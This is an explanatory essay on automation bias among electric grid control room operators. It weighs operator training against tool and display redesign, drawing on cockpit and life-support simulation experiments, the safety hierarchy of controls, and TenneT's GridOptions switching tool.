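# Training versus interface design as the remedy for automation bias in control rooms

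## Control rooms, advisory tools and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of seeking information oneself, even when other evidence contradicts the output. Researchers have studied it in cockpits, hospitals and nuclear plants, and it can arise wherever a person supervises a complex system with software that is usually right, such as in an electric grid control room. Software there forecasts demand, checks the network for weak points and, in a few control rooms, recommends what to do about them. Engineers, trainers and regulators disagree about how to protect operators when the software is wrong. Some want to change the tool, its display or the checks around it, and regard training as a weak control. Others say operators need training regardless of what the screen shows.

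### What a system operator does

A transmission grid carries high-voltage power from power plants to the local networks that serve homes and factories. It stores almost no energy, so generation must match consumption from one second to the next. A mismatch makes the grid's frequency drift from its target (60 hertz in North America), and a large drift triggers protective devices that disconnect generators, which can turn a local problem into a regional one. The system operator is the certified person who monitors and controls the grid in real time. In Europe, the similar term "transmission system operator" refers to the company that runs the grid.

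The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces mandatory grid reliability standards under US federal oversight, and also publishes guidelines. NERC's *Situational Awareness for the System Operator* (2017) lists what an operator at a reliability coordinator should be able to do. A reliability coordinator is an organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area. The operator tracks the frequency, the status and output of generators, and the available reserves. If generation falls short, the operator plans a response, up to ordering utilities to cut off some customers (load shedding). The list also includes watching the status of the monitoring software, because an operator who does not notice that a program has stopped may mistake its last results for current ones.

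Operators must keep the grid stable now and make sure it can survive the next failure. The standard tool for checking the latter is contingency analysis. The program starts from the present state of the grid, simulates the loss of each line, transformer or generator on a list, and flags every loss that would overload the remaining equipment or push voltages out of range. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (2024), NERC standards require transmission operators and reliability coordinators to assess the grid every 30 minutes, and real-time contingency analysis is one of the tools they use. When the program flags nothing, the grid can normally withstand the next failure. But the program can also flag nothing because its model of the network shows a line in service when it is out.

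### Tools that advise

An advisory tool is software that forecasts, diagnoses or recommends an action but leaves the decision to the operator. Contingency analysis is a diagnostic tool. Load and renewable forecasts estimate customer demand and wind and solar output, and operators use them to decide how much other generation to keep ready. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine-learning forecasts and systems that give operators real-time recommendations, partly to speed up decisions.

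A switching recommendation goes further than a forecast because it is an instruction an operator could carry out. Electric current divides among all the paths open to it, so taking a line out of service, or connecting circuits differently inside a substation, shifts power from one route to another. A well-chosen switch can relieve an overloaded line without any change in generation. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review of the field, traces the idea to work in the 1980s. It also cites a 2016 study of the PJM grid in the eastern United States, in which computed switching solutions beat those based on operators' prior knowledge and offline studies. That result is a good reason for operators to take the software's suggestions seriously, but it also means that the best suggestions will often be ones they would not have thought of, which are hard to judge by experience alone.

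According to the review, GridOptions was the first tool for this kind of switching to reach real control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes how it looks up to 24 hours ahead for lines at risk of overload and offers the operator several plans, each with a different balance between grid security and the complexity of the plan. The operator chooses one to carry out, or none. The tool still lacks uncertainty figures, so the operator can compare the plans but cannot see how likely any of them is to work as calculated. An advisory tool is opaque if its user cannot see how it reached its output or how certain that output is. GridOptions is therefore opaque about certainty, though it is fairly open about the merits of its plans.

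### Two errors, and what might prevent them

In *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA's Ames Research Center, the psychologist Linda Skitka divides mistakes from automation bias into two kinds. A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong. For example, an operator opens a line because the software recommended it, although a flow reading on the next screen shows that doing so will overload a neighbouring line. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when a line approaches its limit, no alarm sounds and nobody checks.

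Complacency, a related idea, means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. It is a monitoring habit, whereas the two errors are outcomes. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. It reports that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Control room operators face such competing tasks during a storm.

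Proposals to reduce these errors involve training, display changes or independent checks. Training teaches operators how the tool fails and drills them in checking it. Display changes alter what the operator sees, for example by adding a confidence display or an uncertainty visualization. A confidence display shows how likely the current output is to be right, and it is calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the outputs it marks as 90% likely turn out right. An uncertainty visualization shows the range of possible outcomes, such as a band around a wind forecast. Independent checks require a person, tool or data source that does not depend on the advice to test it. The dispute over which remedy should come first is partly based on the hierarchy of controls, a workplace safety ranking that puts removing a hazard first and procedures and training near the bottom, above only personal protective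 equipment.

A remedy for commission errors may do nothing for omission errors. A low confidence figure beside a recommended switch gives the operator a reason to hesitate, but no figure appears when the tool fails to raise an alarm. Likewise, a rule that a colleague must verify each recommendation does not apply when the tool makes none. A remedy for omission errors has to work without a prompt from the tool, perhaps through a scheduled check of the raw readings or a separate program running on separate data. Training could in principle reduce both errors, but in Skitka's later study of crews and training, instruction reduced commission errors and left omission errors unchanged.

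### How large the effect can be

Skitka's first experiment compared people doing the same job with and without an automated aid. Eighty undergraduates worked on a NASA computer simulation of cockpit tasks. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. At the same time, they had to press one button whenever a gauge entered its red zone and another whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that displayed a message about each event and which button to press. Skitka warned this half that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

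Each student faced 100 events. The aid displayed nothing on six of them, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six events, the aid gave a direction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these directions. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

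Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. Splitting the average scores by whether the aid was working properly shows where the difference came from (the middle row is calculated by subtraction).

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right message | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
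| Aid gave no message or a wrong one | 12 | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events where it was right and about 6 fewer on the events where it failed, or roughly 0.13 more and 0.52 fewer per event. If those rates held, the advantage would disappear once the aid failed on about 20% of events. In the experiment it failed on 12%. The threshold is rough, since people would probably grow warier of a worse aid. A bigger problem with applying the result to the grid is that the score weights every event equally. A student lost one point for missing a gauge, but a missed overload on a transmission line can set off a chain of failures that ends in a blackout. An aid could therefore raise an operator's average score and still make the worst outcomes more likely.

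The students with the aid missed events that the other group caught, even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. Blind faith in the aid therefore does not explain their errors. Off-loading responsibility may explain them better. In a questionnaire, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were 39 people and their answers were collected afterwards.

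Results from students may not carry over to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none had tested experts on tasks that matched their work, and the studies that found it under those same conditions found much weaker evidence. Five of the nine had recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Skitka's students, who took part for course credit, also had little at stake. However, the 2010 review reports both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Skitka's comparison is good evidence that an aid can cause omission errors, because both groups faced identical events, but it is a poor guide to how often a certified system operator would make them.

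More recent work with AI models shows a similar but milder imbalance. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 46 right and 76 wrong. Help based on the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right. On the questions it got wrong, accuracy changed by 5.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not, but they did no worse on those questions than people working unaided. Some apparent over-reliance may therefore be due to the difficulty of the questions.

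### From wrong advice to a wrong action

A wrong recommendation from an advisory tool does no damage until a person acts on it. The operator may not look at other data, may look but not see that the data contradict the advice, or may see the contradiction and either act on it or defer to the tool anyway.

In a grid control room, each of these steps is difficult for a different reason. Looking takes time because operators often have to piece together information from several screens and applications by hand. Operators can see a contradiction only if the other data contain one. If a switching plan rests on a wind forecast for this evening, there may be nothing on the screens at noon to show that the forecast is wrong. Acting on a contradiction means overriding software that has usually been right.

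Skitka ran three further studies to find out where people go wrong. In these, 200 students read short scenarios in which a pilot, a driver or a shift supervisor at a nuclear plant faced a computer and a set of gauges that disagreed. The scenarios stated how reliable each source was, and the students chose which to follow. Skitka scored a choice for the computer as +1 and a choice for the gauges as −1. The averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, so the students showed almost no preference. Because they did not discount the gauges when they were told about the contradiction, Skitka concluded that the commission errors in the simulator came mainly from a failure to look. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since the written scenarios had no joystick and included reliability figures that real operators seldom have.

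In the nuclear scenario, students leaned towards whichever source indicated a shutdown. The average was 0.36 when the computer recommended it and −0.38 when the gauges indicated it. Switching tools mostly recommend taking action, so an operator who notices a conflict may still lean towards the tool's recommendation.

A made-up example puts numbers on the chain. Suppose a tool issues 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. The operator checks 60% of the recommendations against other data, and catches 80% of the errors among those checked. Of the 50 wrong recommendations, then, the operator checks 30 and catches 24. The remaining 26 become wrong actions:

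50 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 26

The numbers in this base case are invented for illustration. The 80% covers both seeing the contradiction and acting on it. The hypothetical operator follows 52% of the wrong advice, somewhat less than the students in Skitka's study, who followed about 65%.

The arithmetic is simplified. It assumes that the operator checks wrong recommendations no more often than right ones, although a good confidence display is meant to change that. It counts every wrong action the same, whether it wastes a little money or blacks out a city. It also leaves out the 950 correct recommendations, some of which a careful operator will check and mistakenly reject. Omission errors are excluded because the base case counts recommendations, and the tool makes none when it fails to flag an overload. How often operators catch such overloads depends on how often they look at the grid unprompted.

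## The case for changing the tool and its display first

In the made-up example of 1,000 recommendations, 26 of the tool's 50 wrong ones became wrong actions. Training can raise the share of recommendations the operator checks (60%) or the share of errors the operator catches among them (80%), while a change to the tool can reduce the number of wrong recommendations. If the tool withheld advice it had poor grounds for, and this removed 30 of the wrong recommendations, an operator with unchanged habits would carry out about 10 of the remaining 20. To reach 10 through training alone, the operator would have to check about 89% of all recommendations and catch 89% of the errors among them, for as long as the tool stayed in use.

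Human factors specialists, who study how people work with equipment, reach the same preference by a more general route.

### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers rank remedies for hazards of every kind. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard also known as MIL-STD-882E, lists five approaches "in order of decreasing effectiveness":

1. "Eliminate hazards through design selection", by choosing a design that does not contain the hazard.
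2. "Reduce risk through design alteration", by making an accident less likely or less severe.
3. "Incorporate engineered features or devices" that interrupt an accident as it develops.
4. "Provide warning devices" that alert people to a dangerous condition.
5. "Incorporate signage, procedures, training, and PPE" (personal protective equipment).

The department adds that programmes should avoid relying on the last group alone when a hazard could cause a catastrophic or critical accident. Its catastrophic category starts at one death or a loss of $10 million, which a wide-area blackout would far exceed. The U.S. Air Force's own safety rules use the same order of priority, taken from an amended edition of the standard.

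Training ranks so low because it works only through people. In the *Hierarchy of Controls* that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) publishes for ordinary workplaces, the top three levels are more effective because they work "without significant human interaction". A guard over a saw blade protects a tired worker as well as an alert one, while training and work rules need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. *System Safety Precedence*, an AcqNotes reference page for defence procurement staff, adds that the protection is lost when a trained person leaves. NIOSH also notes that engineering controls can cost more at the start but tend to be cheaper to run over the long term, especially where they protect many workers. A change to a control room display reaches every operator on every shift.

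The analogy is weak in one respect. NIOSH is concerned with physical exposures, and a guard keeps the hand from the blade whatever the worker is thinking. An advisory tool affects the grid only through an operator's judgement, so many changes to the tool also depend on the operator noticing them and responding. The reason for ranking design above training therefore applies fully to a change that stops wrong advice from appearing, but much less to one that prints a number beside the advice.

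### Why attention drifts from a reliable tool

Psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They reasoned that an operator with several tasks gives less attention to the ones that seem to need it least, and a tool that is nearly always right makes checking its advice look like one of those. If the tool errs once in 200 recommendations, an operator who checks every one will get 199 confirmations for each error found. Skipping a check during a storm frees time for a power line that is visibly overloaded, and almost always does no harm.

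An operator can know that the tool is fallible and still drift in this way, so people who hold this view expect little from a course that teaches operators it is fallible.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the drift as a feedback loop. Correct advice raises trust, and trust reduces the effort people put into checking. Because checking less has no bad consequences, the habit strengthens. A failure of the tool sets off a stronger loop in the other direction, but a good tool rarely fails.

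Seriously wrong advice could be very rare in a control room. If eight operators take turns running a day-ahead tool each evening, and it gives seriously wrong advice once in 200 runs, each operator would encounter such a failure about once every four years. A skill fades when people use it so rarely, and some trained operators will have left before they need it. Refresher courses can slow the fading, but they require the continuing effort that puts training at the bottom of the ranking.

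Training also cannot tell an operator whether today's forecast is one of the bad ones, because that depends on information about today. It can only teach, for example, that evening wind forecasts tend to miss on certain kinds of day. If the forecasting program estimates its own uncertainty but the display leaves it out, even the best-trained operator knows only how accurate such forecasts are on average. I find this the hardest of the practical arguments to answer, and it does not depend on any claim about human weakness.

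### Limiting what the tool offers

If operators stop thinking about a tool that gives them finished answers, designers can make it give them less. The tool could show the state of the equipment and leave the choice of action to the operator, or offer several options with their advantages and drawbacks. It could also withhold advice in conditions for which its developers have not validated it. These measures change the design, so they are high in the department's ranking.

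Some experiments support the idea. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. One aid reported whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots made better decisions with either aid than with none when the aid was accurate, and worse decisions when it was inaccurate, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. Inaccurate aids did more harm when they also recommended an action. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in a simulated military command task, where wrong advice did the most harm when the aid named a single best decision.

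Manzey and colleagues ran a test in a setting closer to a control room. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a computer simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. When something broke, they had to diagnose the fault, order the right repair and hold the system steady by hand until the repair was complete. They also had to log a carbon dioxide reading every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random. All trained for several hours and passed a test on the faults. The researchers told those who would use an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and instructed them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

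Fourteen students worked by hand throughout, and three other groups of fourteen each used a different aid. The first aid gave a diagnosis, the second also listed actions to take, and the third also carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. After 18 correct diagnoses, each aid gave a wrong one.

| Aid | Average time to the correct repair order | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
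|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 (42.9%) |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis, list and execution | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |

Among the students without an aid, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly, so all three aids caused commission errors. The least automated aid caused about as many as the others. The groups are too small to rule out a moderate difference, but students using the most automated aid made slightly fewer of these errors.

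The less automated aids did have other benefits. Students with the most automated aid skipped more of the checking on the hardest faults, where a proper check meant intervening in the system as well as reading gauges. In a final session without the aid, they were also slightly worse than before at holding the system steady by hand, while the other two groups had improved. That result matters to a grid operator who may have to work through a software outage.

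The null result on commission errors is likely because all three aids announced one diagnosis and the repair followed directly from it, so students could make the mistake without the list of actions. In the icing study, by contrast, a pilot who knew only where the ice was still had to decide what to do. Design changes of this kind probably help when they leave the operator a real decision, and a contingency program that names one overloaded line and its cause may leave little to decide. The experiment with students did not include an aid that offered several possible diagnoses, so it is not evidence against that design.

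### Looking without seeing

The same experiment gives the attention account its best support. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, and those readings contradicted the aid unambiguously. Students who caught the error slowed down when they reached the contradictory readings, while those who missed it spent no longer on them than usual. They were still checking as they had been trained to, but had stopped taking in the readings.

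To test this explanation, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students, all of whom used the most automated aid. They halted the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had just seen. Eleven had accepted it. Six of them had left out part of the check. The other five had completed it, but four of them could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been far below normal. Only one student had understood the contradiction and followed the aid anyway.

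This suggests that a rule requiring operators to look at the raw data may not solve the problem. Log files may not reveal it either, because a utility that audited which screens its operators opened would have passed 5 of the 11.

However, the second experiment also contains the best evidence against the flat claim in the 2010 review. Half the students were given a wrong diagnosis at the start of their session, well before the wrong diagnosis on which they were tested. Of these 44 students, 2 (4.5%) made the commission error, compared with 9 of the 44 (20.4%) who had seen only correct diagnoses until the test. Trainers can stage such failures, and Manzey, who had co-written the 2010 review, concluded with colleagues that this experience may be an effective countermeasure and suggested considering it in operator training.

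How long the protection lasts is unclear. Among students who saw five correct diagnoses before the critical one, 6 of the 22 who had not met an early failure made the error, compared with none of the 22 who had. Among those who saw 20 correct diagnoses, the figures were 3 of 22 and 2 of 22. These numbers are too small to establish that the effect faded, and students who had met an early failure kept checking more thoroughly, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings against 92.0%. But the whole session lasted about two hours, so the results are weak evidence in either direction for an operator who meets a bad recommendation once in several years. Trials of training designed to settle the matter have found mixed results.

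### GridOptions as a working example

TenneT, the Dutch transmission system operator, has put the idea of offering several options into practice with its GridOptions tool, which plans switching for a part of the 110-kilovolt grid where a rapid increase in solar parks has strained capacity. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version that covers nine substations. The lines at a substation meet at heavy conductors called busbars, and opening the coupler between two busbars splits the substation in two.

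In the evening, the tool takes the next day's forecasts and uses a fast approximation to calculate the flows for every permitted arrangement of the nine substations. It keeps arrangements that stay within limits for long stretches of the day and links them into day-long plans. It scores each plan on how heavily it loads the lines and how much switching it needs. It varies the weights on those scores at random so that different plans come out best, then groups similar plans and keeps 20 to 30 distinct ones. The simulator that TenneT uses in daily operations then recalculates the flows for each plan in full and runs a contingency analysis. Operators see a table that compares the plans hour by hour with the default of leaving every coupler closed, with warnings in yellow and red.

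The tool uses two kinds of design control. The first is a set of built-in limits that, like the guard on a saw, hold whatever the operator does. For example, the tool never proposes a plan with more than three couplers open at once, and it discards any arrangement in which one further failure would cut off part of the network. The second is a choice of plans, which relies on the operator to compare them. The developers argue that showing evidence for and against a range of options, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject, reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance.

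Nobody has yet tested that claim on bad advice. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, studied the tool with all eight of the senior operators who use it. Every operator completed 11 set tasks, four of them without difficulty. Three operators then worked freely with the tool and rated it 91.7 out of 100 for usability and zero for workload. But the researchers note that they never tested the operators on a case in which the tool's advice was poor. They also note that a busier or more stressful setting might have produced other results, which matters because complacency appears when operators have competing tasks.

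Their record of how operators use the tool raises a further doubt. It divides the work into 20 steps, from deciding to analyse the next day's congestion to looking at the exact switching actions, and every step after opening the tool uses information that the tool displays. Operators may well consult other sources at other times, but the expected pattern of use includes no outside check, and the operators followed that pattern almost exactly.

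Having several options does not make up for this, because all 20 to 30 plans rest on the same power forecasts and the same model of the grid. If the forecast overstates tomorrow's solar output in one region, every plan is wrong in the same direction, and the comparison between them looks normal. The full recalculation by TenneT's own simulator catches errors from the fast approximation, but it starts from the same forecast. Offering options therefore protects against a poor choice by the optimiser much better than against a wrong forecast.

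Withholding a tool's advice in situations it handles poorly would address some of these cases. The closest proposal for the grid appears in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, which cites work by Marot and colleagues on an assistant that alerts the operator in advance when it has low confidence in its own actions, so that the operator can prepare to take over. An early alert is safer than silence, because an operator who is used to hearing about every overload may take silence to mean that there is none. A tool that withholds advice without an alert could therefore replace commission errors with omission errors. Neither approach helps when the tool is wrong and its confidence is high.

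### Where the ranking puts each remedy

The Department of Defense's five groups of controls do not divide into design at the top and training at the bottom, although people who cite the hierarchy of controls in this dispute often treat it that way. The table below matches the five groups to control room remedies. The matching is an interpretation, since the department had military equipment in mind.

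| Control room remedy | Group in the department's order |
|---|---|
| Doing without an advisory tool for the decision | Elimination |
| A tool that offers several options, or gives no advice outside its validated range | Design alteration |
| Software that blocks a switching plan when a separate program finds an overload | Engineered feature |
| Confidence display, uncertainty band or low-confidence alert | Warning device |
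| Required check by a colleague, operator training, or a printed caution about forecast error | Signage, procedures, training and PPE |

A confidence display is thus only one step above training. The department accepts neither a warning nor training as grounds for classing a hazard as eliminated. Trials of confidence displays would have to show whether they deserve even the one-step advantage. A rule that a colleague must verify each recommendation ranks with training, because it is a procedure that people can skip or perform without attention, as the 11 students did. The same check ranks two steps higher if software carries it out and can block the plan.

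The hierarchy supports a narrower claim than "design before training". It favours measures that prevent wrong advice or stop it from taking effect, and it discourages a utility from relying on training alone where a mistake could black out a region. It gives little guidance on choosing between a training course and a coloured percentage on the display. The ranking is also a starting presumption for engineers, and the department requires programmes to validate the effectiveness of the measures they select by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. For GridOptions, that would mean giving it a bad forecast and observing how the operators respond.

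Removing the aid from the simulator, the top option in the ranking, would have eliminated the commission errors it caused but brought back the mistakes it prevented. Students with an aid correctly diagnosed close to 100% of the ordinary faults, compared with about 91% for those working by hand.

Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, had a decision-support tool called the Optimizer for activating control energy, the reserve power that corrects imbalances between supply and demand (Swissgrid, 2026). With management's backing, staff worked to make operators' usage rate as high as possible. The company then turned the tool into a fully automated autopilot. This eliminates automation bias in that task, because no operator is left to defer to the advice. The risk of a wrong activation remains, and now depends on how well the engineers validated the software and how closely somebody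 watches it. The earlier goal is more worrying for a control room that keeps its operators in charge, because a high usage rate could mean either that operators have checked the recommendations or that they have merely stopped questioning them.

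## The case for training operators

Information from a tool is a poor check on that tool's own recommendations. People who put training first therefore argue that operators should understand the grid itself, so that they can test advice from any tool. They say operators who know only the tool can do little more than confirm that it is running.

### Knowledge that does not come from the tool

Suppose two identical lines together carry 600 megawatts between two substations. The tool's network model shows both in service, although a crew has disconnected one. The tool therefore calculates 300 megawatts on each line and reports that the grid would survive the loss of either. The line still in service actually carries all 600, and losing it would cut the connection. An operator who knows that identical lines share power equally, and who sees a meter reading of 600 where the tool calculated 300,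 has reason to doubt the model. The tool may already have discarded that reading as a meter fault.

The knowledge has to cover a wide area, because a plan for one substation can depend on events far away. An operator who tracks the frequency, the generators and the reserves, as NERC expects of operators at a reliability coordinator, already has a picture of the grid when the tool recommends a plan. If that plan relies on power from the north, and two northern generators have just shut down, the operator can see the problem without the tool's help.

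To judge a recommendation, an operator has to know what else would work and with what trade-offs. Operators have this knowledge today partly because they solve problems themselves. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) write in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* that operators resolve contingencies using predetermined procedures and their own experience. The researchers were evaluating a neural-network program that recommends such actions, and they had trouble scoring operators' performance because there is usually more than one way to head off a violation. For the same reason, an operator usually can't judge a recommendation by comparing it with a single correct answer.

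### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why good automation can increase the need for training. It mainly discusses industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, usually including abnormal conditions. Handling these conditions requires knowing how the plant behaves. People develop this knowledge only by acting and seeing the result, and they recall it efficiently only if they use it often. Operators get this practice in their normal work at a plant with frequent alarms, but not at one that runs smoothly for months. When a smoothly running plant fails, its operators need more skill than usual because something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems "may need the greatest investment in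 human operator training".

Skill loss may take a generation to appear. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. A control room that introduces a switching tool next year will have staff who used to plan switching without it. In twenty years it may have none, so a good record in the early years would be a poor guide to later performance.

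Grid control rooms are less automated than the plants Bainbridge had in mind. The technology in traditional control centres mainly advises the operator, according to *Enhanced System Supervision and Control* (Dimeas, Hatziargyriou and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission. The one automatic control loop in almost all transmission control centres is load-frequency control, which adjusts generation to hold the frequency steady. System operators still make most decisions, so their skills should fade more slowly than those of someone who only watches. But Bainbridge expected advice to weaken operators' skills too, because an operator who follows it gets no practice in working out the answer.

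The same paper also contains one of the best arguments against relying on training. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people can, no one can check those decisions one by one in real time. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and Bainbridge called even this an "impossible task" where human judgement was already inadequate. This may apply to some switching tools, since computed solutions beat those based on operators' knowledge in the PJM study. A well-trained operator can still notice that a plan leaves a city dependent on one line or counts on a generator that is out of service, but training cannot teach anyone to see whether it is the best available plan.

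Bainbridge also cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that automatic alarms have to detect rare faults. Her case for training is therefore mostly about what operators do once they know something is wrong.

### Failures that designers did not foresee

Designers choose what a display shows by anticipating the situations operators will face, and they cannot anticipate all of them. Bainbridge warned that a screen ideal for normal conditions can hide the start of abnormal ones. A table of switching plans might compare line loadings and the number of actions but omit the age of the data, because its designers assumed the data would always be current.

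The National Research Council, in *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), describes a construction worker with a backhoe who cut the power supply to the New York centre that handles aircraft near the area's airports. The council doubted that any reliability analyst could have estimated the likelihood of such an event in advance. It also judged that controllers can clearly outperform automation on problems that demand creativity or knowledge from distant fields, as long as they have accurate information that stays in view. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more broadly that designers tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, but that their own remedies, including training and design, would seldom work without it.

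However, the council says controllers are weak at noticing rare, unexpected events. People are therefore better at solving an unforeseen problem than at detecting one, and they solve it best when the display gives them good information. This supports training operators to respond to surprises, but gives less reason to expect training to prevent omission errors.

Written procedures are incomplete in the same way as displays. Bainbridge observed that procedures cannot cover every possibility, so a company that trains operators only to follow instructions still depends on them to improvise in situations the instructions don't cover.

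### What a confidence figure leaves to the operator

Operators still need training to use a confidence display, because they have to interpret the figure. "90%" beside a switching plan could mean that the plan is 90% likely to keep every line within its limits, or that it is 90% likely to be the best of the plans the tool compared. If it means the second, every plan might still be unsafe. Whether 90% is high enough also depends on what happens in the other 10% of cases. A 10% chance of paying for unneeded generation may be acceptable where the same chance of losing a major line is not.

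Even a calibrated figure can mislead on a particular day. Take a made-up tool that marks 1,000 recommendations as 90% likely to be right, of which 900 turn out right:

| Conditions | Recommendations marked 90% | Right | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice forming on wind turbines | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All other days | 900 | 840 | 93% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The tool's accuracy figure is calibrated overall, but on an icy day it is 30 percentage points too high. An operator who knows that ice cuts wind output, and that it is freezing at the wind farms, can discount the figure. Designers could make the same correction by calibrating the tool separately for icy days. The argument for training is strongest for conditions that designers have not yet noticed or have too few past cases to calibrate for.

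### What a tool's buyer can change

The practical case for training is that a utility controls its training but often not its software. A transmission control room usually runs on two linked systems. The supervisory control and data acquisition system (SCADA) collects measurements and sends commands, and the energy management system (EMS) uses the measurements to analyse the grid.

*Vendor Agnostic Solutions for Next-Generation Control Room Eco-Systems* (2025), a position paper from ENTSO-E, the association of 40 European transmission system operators, reports that most European transmission system operators run a single integrated control system from one or a few vendors. Such systems have historically come with their own operator interface, communications and databases, "locked and solely driven by single vendors". Replacing one is costly and takes several years. Adding to one can also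 be difficult, because only the vendor can inspect and adapt many of these systems. A company that wants to feed new data into its system may have to develop the connection jointly with the vendor. A utility that wanted its screens to show an uncertainty band from a separate forecasting program would probably face this obstacle.

Dimeas and colleagues describe further barriers. Vendors tailor proprietary products to individual customers and modify standard communication protocols, which makes it harder for systems from different suppliers to exchange data. Older systems also lack modern protection against cyberattacks, so utilities often have to restrict access to them.

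The North American evidence is thinner. Slides on the U.S. Department of Energy's website list a "vendor independent presentation layer" among the features for control centre architecture, which suggests that operators' screens have usually depended on the vendor. *The Way Ahead*, an article in the trade magazine T&D World, attributes this to developers having built energy management systems around SCADA and tied the operator interface to the measurement and communications equipment. Hitachi Energy's *Network Manager Energy Management System (EMS)* page, by contrast, advertises an open platform that integrates easily with a utility's other information systems. That is marketing text, and exchanging data with other systems does not necessarily let a customer redesign the operator's screen.

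These examples concern control systems in general. They show that changing a screen can be slow and expensive, but none involves a utility that asked for a confidence display and could not get one. A grid company also has more control over the interface of a tool it helps to develop, such as TenneT's GridOptions. Even with a vendor's locked product, a utility can choose which decisions to use it for, or require a second check before anyone acts on its advice. Training is rarely a utility's only option, though it may be the one that meets the least resistance.

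### How trainers would go about it

The simplest method is to teach operators about the two errors, with a case of each, and then have them practise a habit against each one. To avoid commission errors, they compare the tool's recommendation with data the tool does not use. To avoid omission errors, they scan the raw readings at set times, even when the tool has flagged nothing.

Training has to include practice. Bainbridge expected people to understand and remember little of what they learn in a classroom without exercises. The exercises also have to test understanding. She noted that people can write numbers in a log without noticing what they are, and the students in Manzey and colleagues' study similarly opened the right readings without taking them in. An instructor could ask operators to predict a line's flow before they look at the meter, or stop the exercise and ask what they have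 just seen.

A simulator lets operators act and see the consequences, and how realistic it has to be depends on the skill. According to Bainbridge, a very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and simple pictures can teach people to recognise some faults. Faults that show up as changes over time need a dynamic simulator, and fast reactions need one that closely reproduces the real system. For a day-ahead switching tool, a modest program that recalculates the flows after each switch might be enough. Training for a storm that takes out several lines in ten minutes would need a much more realistic simulator.

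Ian Nimmo, a control room consultant, makes similar recommendations for process plants in *Automation, Operators and the bottom line* (2007). He wants companies to define the competencies each operator needs and to provide regular practice in critical responses. He also proposes a training room near the control room, where operators could follow a real disturbance and test theories about its cause on a simulator.

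Exercises also need a way to score the results. Wenskovitch and colleagues propose measures that instructors could adapt: how long an operator takes to put a solution in place, how much equipment the operator changes, and how far the grid remains outside its limits. They devised the measures to evaluate the recommendation program and tried them with a single pilot participant. An exercise could include both good and bad recommendations so that rejecting everything would not guarantee a high score.

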